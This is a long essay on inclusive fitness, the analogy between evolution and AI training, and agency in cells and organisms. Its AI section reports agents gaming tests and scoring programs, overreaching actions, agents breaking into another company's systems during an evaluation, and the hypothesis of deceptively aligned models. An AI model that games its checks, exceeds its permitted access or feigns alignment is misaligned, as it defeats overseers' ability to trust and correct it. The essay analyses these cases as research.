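Help counts towards the inclusive fitness of the animal that gives it. If a bird helps its parents and later gets help with its own chicks, any extra chicks that result count for its helpers. Counting them for the bird as well would exaggerate the benefit of helping. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend this rule against Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who proposed also counting the help and harm an individual receives. Wild and West reply that Fromhage and Jennions misread Hamilton as excluding all social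 effects. They interpret him as excluding only the effects of neighbours' departures from average behaviour, and keeping those that everyone in the population experiences.

Selection for inclusive fitness can still reduce the average number of offspring, as Lehmann and Rousset (2014) show in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*. For example, if a mutation gives its carrier one more offspring but leaves a neighbour with three fewer, and their relatedness is 0.1, the effect on the carrier's inclusive fitness is 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The mutation therefore spreads, even though each carrier causes a net loss of two offspring. In extreme cases, this kind of selection can drive a population extinct.

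### Grafen's links

Alan Grafen has tried to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. He describes changes in gene frequency with the Price equation, and the organism's choice with an optimisation programme, which consists of a set of possible traits and a quantity to maximise. Two ideas connect them. There is scope for selection if organisms differ in fitness, and there is potential for positive selection if some possible trait would spread if it appeared. Grafen proves four links:

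- If every organism has the best possible trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If they differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best possible trait.

Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, interprets the links between gene frequency change and optimisation broadly as showing that gene frequencies always change in the direction of greater inclusive fitness. He also concludes that if a population is at equilibrium and no feasible mutation could spread, its members are maximising their inclusive fitness. He explicitly says this does not mean that the population's mean fitness is maximised.

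His proof assumes that fitness does not depend on how common a trait is, and that the effects of different animals' behaviour add up. The game violates both assumptions. An animal that cooperates gives a defector 4 extra offspring but a cooperator only 3. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that in such cases it is unclear how much of the effect to credit to each animal, and so how to define inclusive fitness. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar doubts that frequency-dependent selection maximises anything closely related to fitness.

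Birch finds a further gap even when these assumptions hold. Suppose that a gene has two versions, A and B, and that organisms with one of each are the fittest. If every organism is AB, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But after random mating, about a quarter of the offspring will be AA and a quarter BB, so the population was not at equilibrium. Conversely, the sickle-cell mixture is stable although its members differ in fitness. Such cases, which Grafen has discussed himself, do not refute his links, but they show that we cannot infer from them whether a population will reach the best traits or keep them. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that biologists need evidence to justify assuming that organisms are well adapted, because theory alone cannot justify it.

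### When organisms behave like agents

Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness is only an approximation, but they consider it indispensable for studying social behaviour. It lets biologists make testable predictions about how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, without knowing which genes are involved.

The approximation is most reliable when a population is near a stable equilibrium. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* describes a trait as stable if, in a population that already has it, no rare mutant with a different trait would spread better. Defection passes this test in the game, but cooperation fails because a defector among cooperators has 5 offspring while each cooperator has 3.

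Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell mixture might be a temporary stop, since a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia could replace it. Hammerstein argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium. But a population reaches it only if the right mutations appear and selection keeps favouring the same traits for long enough. A species that has just moved to a new habitat may be far from such an equilibrium.

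Birch suggests using this limitation to generate hypotheses. If biologists find that a trait is close to the best possible, they can ask what kind of mating, inheritance and social life allowed selection to produce it, and then look for evidence of those conditions. This seems a better use of agential thinking than assuming that every trait is the best available.

### Why evolution has no goal

Natural selection, unlike a person, cannot accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose that two mutations each reduce fitness to 0.9 on their own but together raise it to 1.2, compared with 1 for organisms with neither. After 20 generations, the ratio of organisms with one mutation to those with neither will have fallen to about 12 per cent of its starting value (0.9²⁰). Chance may preserve the first mutation until the second appears, but selection acts against it throughout, because the later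 benefit cannot affect earlier generations.

On Nagel's analysis, a population can still look goal-directed. If cooperators join a population of defectors, selection removes them, and it does so from any starting mixture that includes defectors. This is both persistence and plasticity. However, the present mixture and the payoffs completely determine the correction. In one generation, the share of cooperators changes by

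−p(1 − p)(1 + p) / (1 + 3p − p²)

The population therefore fails Nagel's independence condition, just as the ball in the bowl does. Anyone who counts the ball as slightly goal-directed should probably count the population as slightly goal-directed too. But the population's goal would then be universal defection, which gives it the lowest possible mean fitness.

Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with lenses because eyes helped both reproduce. This similarity can make evolution on a larger scale seem to have goals too, but we do not need a goal of producing eyes to explain it. Many fish that live in dark caves, where eyes do not help them reproduce, have lost their eyes, and selection does not restore them as long as the fish stay in the dark.

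Mayr, who denied that evolution is teleonomic, could point out that no program directs it towards an end. A population's stored genes exist before later generations do, but they help to build individual organisms and do not specify which genes will be common a thousand generations later. However, Mayr thought that the weight in a loaded die is a program. If it is, the payoffs in the game seem to be one too, since they make universal defection almost certain. A stricter definition that excluded the payoffs would probably exclude the weight as well.

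## Evolution as an analogy for training objectives

Natural selection has no goal and does not always raise fitness, but it has shaped organisms whose traits mostly contribute to their inclusive fitness. Some researchers take this as a guide to what happens when developers train an AI system. A cautious version of their argument is:

1. Natural selection favoured traits that increased our ancestors' inclusive fitness.
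2. It produced people who want food, sex and status rather than inclusive fitness itself, and who often use contraception.
3. Gradient descent also shapes a network according to how well it performs on an objective.
4. So training a system on an objective need not produce a system that wants that objective.

Contraception is the standard example because it lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children. Before people had reliable contraception, that desire usually led to children.

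### From adaptations to mesa-optimisers

The first two premises come from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Natural selection leaves an animal with mechanisms that worked for its ancestors, but cannot adjust its behaviour to its present situation. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they had argued that these mechanisms produce adaptive behaviour only where present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant ways. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers.

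In an unfamiliar position, a chess program calculates which moves lead to checkmate, but taste buds do not calculate which foods lead to descendants. This difference counts against the objection that organisms might try to maximise fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program tries to win by executing instructions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) applied the idea to AI. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. If training produces a network that searches, the paper calls the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The two may have different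 objectives. In the paper's example, evolution is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers. Plants only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, while people can plan, and may plan not to have children.

A toy model in the same paper suggests when training would favour a network that searches. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy, and the base optimiser has P units of effort to spend. It spends f(x) of them on making a network that can do x units of searching in any situation, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

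(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose 100 units of optimization power can be used on ready-made responses or on search. If there are 5 kinds of situation, using everything on ready-made responses gives each one 20 units, while using everything on search gives each one 10. If there are 50 kinds, ready-made responses give each one only 2 units, while search still gives each one 10. Varied surroundings therefore favour search, which may be why animals with brains do so much of it.

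Hubinger and colleagues called evolution only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument as the claim that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, or sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a large one once people could make junk food.

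*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book barely justifies its central claim that AI systems will end up with alien preferences no matter how people train them. The objection is fair if the evolutionary example is the only support for that claim, since the three premises above imply only that a system's preferences need not match its training objective.

### Two ways to draw the analogy

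The analogy so far has compared evolution to training and a human being to the trained model. Critics prefer to compare training to the learning a person does during life. In their version, the genome corresponds to the network's architecture and the reward that developers choose.

| | Evolution as training | Lifetime learning as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection | Learning from experience |
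| Training objective | Inclusive fitness | The brain's reward signals |
| Trained system | A human being | A person's brain after learning |
| Designer | None | Natural selection, in place of the developers |
| What contraception shows | The system wants something other than the objective | The reward no longer leads to what the designer "selected" it for |

On the lifetime version, people like ice cream because eating it was rewarding. *Against most AI risk analogies* describes this as a difference between training runs. Ancestral and modern people each learned from their own surroundings, so they unsurprisingly learned to like different things. Evolution did not train humans in the ancestral environment and then release those same humans into the modern one.

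The conclusion depends on whether training is compared to evolution or to lifetime learning. If training is like evolution, contraception is evidence that a system may not adopt the objective it was selected on. If training is like lifetime learning, people who use contraception are still doing something their reward signals encouraged, and the lesson for developers is to choose rewards carefully. Developers have an advantage over natural selection here because they can think about the results in advance.

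The lifetime version does not entirely remove the problem. The forum comment *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that people's values differ both from whatever would maximise their future rewards and from inclusive fitness. For example, someone may refuse to try heroin even though they expect it to feel very good. The comment predicts two similar gaps in AI, between a system's values and its performance in training, and between its values and what its creators wanted. It argues that the second gap is likely to be much smaller than the gap between human values and fitness.

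Neither version fits a language model exactly. A baby is born with a brain already organised by genes, whereas a network usually starts with random weights, so gradient descent has to do some of what evolution did for the baby as well as what experience does. The choice between the versions still matters, because contraception directly supports the conclusion about objectives only if evolution is the training process.

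### Pope's criticism

Quintin Pope made a related objection to a different use of evolution. Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the possibility that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while the training that kept it safe does not. The usual precedent is humans, whose power over their surroundings grew enormously without much change in their brains.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capabilities jumped for reasons specific to evolution. The animals of one generation collectively perform billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only a slight change in how common various traits are. Humans escaped this limit by passing on what they learned through culture. AI training does not have this limit, because each step builds on the weights that earlier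 steps produced, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

"Lost" is a little too strong, since some animals, such as songbirds, also learn from adults. But humans pass on far more, and Pope's explanation does weaken the precedent. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that explaining one development in human history doesn't mean we should stop citing evolution altogether. By that standard, we would have to reject most arguments from past cases. This is right, but an explanation can still help us judge which past cases are relevant. If human abilities grew suddenly because culture removed a bottleneck, that growth is poor evidence about a system that never had the bottleneck.

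Pope's argument about lost learning concerns abilities, so it does not refute the argument from contraception, which concerns goals. To apply Pope's argument to goals, a critic also has to show that lifetime learning is a better analogy for training than evolution.

### Where the two processes differ

The human genome is too small to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, put the genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model they discuss, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. Critics of the analogy can therefore argue that evolution had to rely on crude guides such as sweetness, while training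 can shape a network's aims in much finer detail.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson. They think that a small genome could more easily build people who care about their friends than store a complete guide to faking friendship, but that a large network has room for the guide. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as models, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A network does not start with a humanlike brain, so it cannot predict people this way.

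Yudkowsky and Soares's reply shows that finer control does not guarantee better aims, but it does not show that the aims will be worse, because a network with room for fake friendship also has room for real friendship. The reply also weakens their own argument, since the more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less we can infer from human evolution about what training will produce. They themselves warn against general biological analogies and recommend using narrow ones with care.

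The two processes also differ in how much feedback they give. An animal's number of offspring depends on everything it did in its life, and does not show which of its actions helped. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection on our ancestors could extract only a handful of bits of information in each generation. In pretraining, a network gets a separate loss for every token. This lets developers correct behaviour much more precisely, but the loss still measures outputs, not the aims behind them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Even feedback after each step would not distinguish seeking doors from seeking red things. Reinforcement learning with one reward at the end of a long task gives less feedback than pretraining, so it is more like reproduction in this respect.

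Developers can also examine their models and correct them, whereas evolution had no overseer to notice contraception and correct for it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training with animal breeding. A breeder who wants friendly dogs can test each litter in new places and stop breeding from dogs that bite. This comparison fits developers who test and retrain their models better than evolution does, and is more encouraging, since breeders have often got roughly the temperament they wanted.

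A breeder can only select against faults that show up in the tests. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible case they call deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective and performs well on it only as a means to some other end. More tests of the same kind would not correct such a system and might even favour it. Breeding has no close equivalent, because a dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for.

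Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they perceived, so they could not work out what natural selection favoured. To aim at fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of it. A child would also have had to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, and it was far simpler for evolution to make stubbed toes hurt. Language models, by contrast, encounter text about rewards, tests and developers' intentions during pretraining, so they may already have the concepts they need to aim at any of these.

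Understanding an objective does not make people adopt it, since biologists who understand inclusive fitness still use contraception. But Hamilton defined inclusive fitness only in 1964, so natural selection has had no time to favour people who understand and pursue it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, acts on models that already understand what a reward is. Human evolution includes no comparable case, so it gives little guidance about which aims such a model will adopt.

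### Whether models come to pursue the score

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that we should not expect agents trained by reinforcement learning to want reward for its own sake. The reward determines how training changes the weights, but the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would give up the pizza to get the reward signal.

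Turner therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training does not simply copy an objective into a system. But his point also counts against the common fear that a trained AI agent will naturally try to seize control of its own reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning to predict what its actions will lead to. The limit matters because a system that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's conclusion for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

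Faulty scoring may also favour agents that pursue a high score. Suppose an agent trying to write working programs earns the reward on 80 per cent of tasks, and an agent trying to get a high score also exploits faulty tests on half of the rest. The second agent earns the reward on 90 per cent of tasks, so training favours it. But an agent that habitually exploits faulty tests, with no interest in the score, would also earn the reward on 90 per cent. We cannot tell from the rewards alone which of these last two agents training will produce.

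Models now often exploit faulty tests. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, replies that this is different from what he denied, because in nearly all known cases the model found an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and did not search for whatever would maximise its reward signal. The distinction is useful, but it fits awkwardly with his 2022 definition, under which an agent can be a reward optimiser without representing reward. An agent that reliably chose a rewarded cheat over an unrewarded working program would seem to meet that definition. Researchers could test whether it was pursuing the score itself by letting it choose between passing the tests with no score recorded and getting a high score without passing them.

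METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, writes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

A month later, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's interpretation was that the agents were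 trying to understand how the scoring program worked. The investigators' report also describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered another agent's activity malicious.

This is closer to pursuing the score than writing expected answers into a program is, because the agents targeted the scoring program itself. But they may only have wanted it to accept their answers so they could finish the task. Within one evaluation, that aim and a general desire for high scores lead to much the same behaviour. The transcripts are also imperfect evidence of motives, since noze reports that 7 per cent of those METR examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants researchers to study the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

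If models do come to want high scores, they will be less like humans than the evolutionary argument suggests, because few people want inclusive fitness. The models would have a goal very close to the training objective, and the danger would come from the difference between a high score and what the developers intended. That would be a reason to worry about AI, but it would count against using the example of contraception to predict how AI will go wrong.

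### From a possibility to a rate

Human evolution shows that a process can select systems for one outcome and produce systems that want something else. This holds even though "selected for inclusive fitness" is only an approximation. For neural networks, the argument no longer depends on evolution, because the agent that ran past its coin to the end of the level is a more direct example.

It is less clear whether this tends to happen, though Hubinger and colleagues give general reasons to expect it. Many objectives may fit the training data equally well, and a simple substitute such as avoiding pain can save a system a lot of calculation. Gradient descent may also find a substitute first, because pursuing the real objective requires all the understanding that the substitute does, and more. Human evolution illustrates these reasons well, but how strongly they apply depends on the system. For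 example, a substitute saves less calculation if the network already has a good concept of what its developers want.

We cannot infer from the human case how often training will go wrong. Suppose we treated humans as one randomly chosen training run and initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After seeing one failure, our 95 per cent range for the rate would be about 16 to 99 per cent. Even this range is too precise, because humans are not a random sample from any population that includes neural networks. We also cannot infer from one failure how serious the next will be. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates the claim that people trade fitness off against other values, which it treats as hardly controversial, from the claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only as much as we care about fitness.

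*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists other parallels between evolution and machine learning, including arms races in which attackers usually beat defenders. Such parallels might make the comparison more credible, but they would not supply the missing rate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little evidence for its claims, though their company develops AI and so has a stake in the dispute. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that we now have much better evidence from trained models. If we do, we should rely on it instead of the analogy, just as we would estimate a war's casualties from reports of that war rather than from the average war.

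Soares would answer that present models have not yet had their equivalent of junk food or contraception, so their helpfulness today may not last. This is a good reason not to rely on ordinary use as a test. Researchers could give a model new abilities or options that separate what it was rewarded for from whatever accompanied it in training, and see which it pursues. Repeating this across many models would give a failure rate for those models and options, though more capable systems might still find options that nobody thought to test.

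## Agency in cells, tissues and whole organisms

The comparison between evolution and training treats an organism mainly as a product of natural selection. Some biologists and philosophers think this leaves out the organism's role as an agent, whose own activity shapes how it develops and evolves. Others hold that goal-directedness occurs at every scale of life, from networks of molecules upwards, and perhaps outside life too. Neither claim implies the other, though people often conflate them. Someone who thinks agency sets organisms apart has a reason to deny that a thermostat or a network of genes is an agent.

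### Organisms that shape their own development

Denis Walsh defended organismal agency in his 2015 book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*. He thinks biologists have relied too much on genes to explain evolution, and that organisms adapt because they pursue goals and respond to the opportunities and obstacles around them. He calls this view Situated Darwinism. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of the book, finds the view consistent with existing research and a useful corrective to the idea that biology is fundamentally only about genes. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh argued that thinking of organisms as agents could help explain how traits develop, how offspring inherit them and how new ones arise.

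Moczek's research on dung beetles shows the sort of activity they mean. A female buries a ball of dung with an egg in it, and the larva eats the ball from the inside, reworking the dung as it goes. In 2017 Daniel Schwab, Sofia Casasa and Moczek removed the effects of this reworking. Larvae of some species grew less well, and the differences between males and females shrank. The larva therefore helps make the conditions in which it develops and in which selection acts on it.

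Critics can accept such results and say that selection favoured larvae that rework their dung, so the behaviour is one more evolved trait. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that a scientific account of agency should locate agency among natural causes and show that explanations cannot do without it. The beetle case easily meets the first requirement, because a larva's movements are ordinary causes, but it is much less clear that explaining those movements requires agency.

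Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, give a more modest account. They still hold that a thing is goal-directed because an external field directs it, but they distinguish goal-directedness from self-direction. How much agency a thing has depends on how many directing structures it contains and how deeply they are nested. On this account, a cell following a gradient in an embryo has some agency, but much less than the animal it will be part of.

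### Measuring an agent by its goals

The biologist Michael Levin is the best-known defender of the view that goals exist at every scale. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) sets out his framework, TAME. It belongs to the study of basal cognition, the term that Pamela Lyon and others use for sensing, memory and problem-solving in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. Levin argues that no sharp line separates true cognition from "just physics". His reasons are that parents without preferences never had offspring that suddenly had them, that every person began as a single cell, and that engineers can combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion.

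This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that the simplest systems have cognition. They could lack it entirely even if there is no exact point where cognition begins, just as a man can have no hair at all even though no single lost hair made him bald.

Levin compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue, in space and time. A microbe responds to conditions very near it and remembers them only briefly. A rat can plan a little, but it cannot work towards an event two months away in the next town. A person can devote a lifetime to the future of the planet. Levin calls the boundary of these goals a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another. The size of the cone does not depend on how far the agent can sense. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* makes a similar distinction between the physical states a system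 could get into and the states it can care about.

Using this measure requires knowing what the goals are. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and eat them in winter, and young squirrels bury them before they have ever seen a winter. The same behaviour would give a squirrel a cone extending over months if its goal is to have food in January, but only a few minutes if its goal is just to get this nut underground.

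Levin also ranks systems by what he calls persuadability. To change what a clock does, someone has to alter its parts. A thermostat has a setting to adjust, an animal responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. Levin thinks the right description of a system is the one that allows the best prediction and control for the least effort, and that only experiments can show which description that is. For example, people have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, which nobody could do by controlling the birds' neurons one at a time. By contrast, a thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but supposing that it knows which is which adds nothing to the thermodynamic explanation.

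### How a bacterium finds food

Chemotaxis, the movement of cells towards or away from chemicals, is the best-understood case of apparent goal-seeking without a brain. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight run for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random direction. It cannot steer, but it can make good runs longer:

1. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY.
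2. CheY with phosphate binds to the motors that turn the bacterium's tails and makes a tumble more likely.
3. When an attractive chemical such as a sugar binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so the bacterium keeps going.
4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity.

The methyl groups record the recent concentration, so the bacterium responds to changes in concentration rather than its level. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 by suddenly mixing bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant. The concentration was the same everywhere, so there was nothing to swim towards, but the bacteria stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards more attractant.

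In a simple model of this, CheA's activity is A = m − c, where c is the concentration and m is the effect of the methyl groups, which changes by 0.5(1 − A) at each step. If A is 1 and c jumps by 1, A drops to 0 and then recovers to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If c instead changes steadily, A settles at 0.8 when c rises by 0.1 per step and at 1.2 when c falls by 0.1 per step. Suppose the bacterium tumbles A times a second on average. If we ignore the time A takes to settle, runs up the gradient last 1.25 seconds on average and runs down it last about 0.83 seconds. At 20 micrometres a second, the bacterium travels 25 micrometres in an average run up the gradient and about 17 in an average run down it, so it drifts towards the sugar even though every new direction is random.

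This behaviour has both persistence and plasticity, so on Nagel's analysis it is a strong candidate for having a goal, but it is harder to say which goal. The feedback inside the cell restores CheA's activity, the whole cell moves to higher concentrations, and selection presumably favoured this because it led to food. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, which raises the same problem as the frog that snaps at pellets. Biologists can instead explain the behaviour by its mechanism, which they can describe in detail without mentioning a goal.

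### Rebuilding a face and a head

Bodies can also correct their shape. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin caused facial defects in embryos of the frog *Xenopus* and measured the positions of the tadpoles' facial structures as they grew. Over the first few months, misplaced jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions. Some took paths that differed significantly from those in normal development.

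The unusual paths are the most important result, because a fixed list of movements would have carried a displaced jaw to the wrong place. But the tadpole need not contain a plan of a face. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that the structures measure their position relative to nearby organs. Each could then move until its neighbours were at the right distance, and a normal face would result. If researchers held one organ in the wrong place and the others arranged themselves around it, that would be evidence that the organs follow local rules rather than a goal for the whole face.

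Planarian flatworms can regrow a head and a tail from a piece of the middle. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues soaked such pieces for two days in octanol, which closes the channels that let neighbouring cells share electrical signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the rest looked normal. But when the researchers later cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, about a quarter of those pieces also became two-headed. The treatment had not changed the worms' DNA. In 2015 Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues used the same chemical on another planarian species, and the worms grew heads shaped like those of related species. The heads returned to normal within weeks.

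Levin interprets such results as changes to a stored memory of the worm's correct shape, like a new setting on a thermostat. Alternatively, the tissue may have several stable states, and the octanol may have moved it from one to another. Such a state could persist and affect later regeneration without representing the worm's shape. Blocking a protein called β-catenin can also produce a head in place of a tail, so the electrical change may simply act on the chemical signals that determine which one grows.

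The existing results fit a switch between a few outcomes at least as well as an adjustable setting. After octanol treatment, pieces of worm grew one head, two heads or the head of a related species, and researchers could not choose which outcome a particular piece would produce. It would be evidence for a stored goal if researchers could set something in the tissue to many values and the worm grew the corresponding shape each time, whatever piece it started from. The same test distinguished the robot that stored the number of its target square from the one that followed a table.

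Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, also cite flatworms placed in water containing barium. Barium blocks potassium channels, and the worms' heads break down. The worms then change the activity of only a few genes and grow new heads that barium does not harm. Flatworms do not meet barium in the wild, so selection cannot have prepared them for it specifically. However, Levin acknowledges that the cells may respond to barium as they would to other causes of overexcitation, a stress their ancestors did face. The worms would then be applying an old response to a new cause, which is still useful flexibility but less impressive than finding the right genes from scratch.

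### Conditioning in models of gene networks

In a gene regulatory network, the products of some genes switch other genes on or off. In 2021 Surama Biswas, Levin and colleagues tested computer models of such networks for learning. They looked for a stimulus that produced a certain response and a neutral one that did not, applied the two together, and then applied the neutral one alone. In some models the neutral stimulus now produced the response, as the sound of a metronome came to make Pavlov's dogs salivate. The connections between the genes had not changed, so the memory consisted of changed levels of the genes' products.

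A circuit with one memory unit can do the same. Let U, N and M be 1 when the original stimulus, the neutral stimulus and the memory unit are on, and 0 when they are off. M is on whenever U + N + 2M is at least 2, and the response occurs if U is on or if N and M are both on. At first, the neutral stimulus alone makes the sum 1, so M stays off and there is no response. Applying both stimuli together raises the sum to 2, which switches M on. M then stays on because 2M is already 2, so the neutral stimulus alone now produces the response.

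This is conditioning if we define conditioning by its effects on later behaviour. But it needs only a switch that holds its position, so finding it in a gene network does not show that the network resembles a dog in other ways. For example, a dog stops salivating if the food stops coming, but this circuit cannot lose its response. Levin and Resnik hope that doctors will one day condition patients' cells to respond to drugs. If that worked in living tissue, it would be good evidence that treating gene networks as learners is useful.

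### Numbers that sort themselves

Living tissue may contain mechanisms that nobody has found yet, so an apparently surprising ability may have an ordinary hidden cause. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied short programs for putting numbers in order. Such a program normally controls the whole list. They instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own rule:

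- **Bubble sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- **Insertion sort:** a cell moves left past larger neighbours once the cells to its left are in order.
- **Selection sort:** a cell tries to take a target position, at first the leftmost, and moves its target to the right if a smaller cell is already there.

Lists of 100 cells sorted themselves under all three rules. The researchers then "froze" some cells so that they could not start a swap, and the self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than centrally controlled ones. With one frozen cell that others could still move, bubble sort averaged no errors over 100 trials, because every pair of neighbours still included a cell that could start a swap. When the others could not move the frozen cell either, the average rose to 1.91 errors.

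Their most striking claim is that the lists show "delayed gratification", moving away from a goal to get closer later, as a dog goes round a fence to reach food. They measured order by the share of cells that were larger than the cell on their left. This share sometimes fell before rising further, and they calculated an index of the later gains relative to the falls. In bubble sort the index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and in insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

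Whether the lists move away from their goal depends on how we measure order. In the list 2 4 1 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2 1 4 3, in which only one is, so the list seems less sorted. But the total number of pairs in the wrong order, including those that are not neighbours, falls from three to two. Every swap in bubble or insertion sort corrects exactly one such pair and leaves the others unchanged. By this count, these lists never move away from being sorted, with or without frozen cells, whereas the dog does get further from the food. This argument does not apply to selection sort, where cells can swap over longer distances, but selection sort also shows no clear trend.

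Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different rules. No rule referred to a neighbour's kind, yet cells of the same kind clustered together during sorting. At the start, about half of neighbours were of the same kind. As a check, the researchers ran mixtures in which both kinds followed the same rule and differed only in their labels.

| Mixture | Highest share, different rules | Highest share, same rule |
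|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

They suggest that the clustering comes from differences in speed. A list of selection cells needed about 1,100 swaps, while the other kinds needed over 2,400, so selection cells would reach their places first and end up together. To test this, they allowed repeated numbers, so that sorting the list no longer had to break up the clusters. The two mixtures with selection cells stayed clustered to the end, with shares of 0.65 and 0.70, as expected if speed causes the clustering. Runners of different speeds also separate into groups during a race, without trying to stay near others of the same speed.

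Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that the cells act as if they had a strong affinity for their own kind, and that this behaviour may aim for a particular level of clustering. To show that clustering is a goal, researchers would need to break up the clusters partway through and see whether they re-formed. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) suggests a stricter standard. An ability can belong to the whole system, and not just to its parts or design, if the system acquired it through experience that changed how its parts are related. The sorting lists do not meet this standard, since their rules never change.

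### Does talk of agency help?

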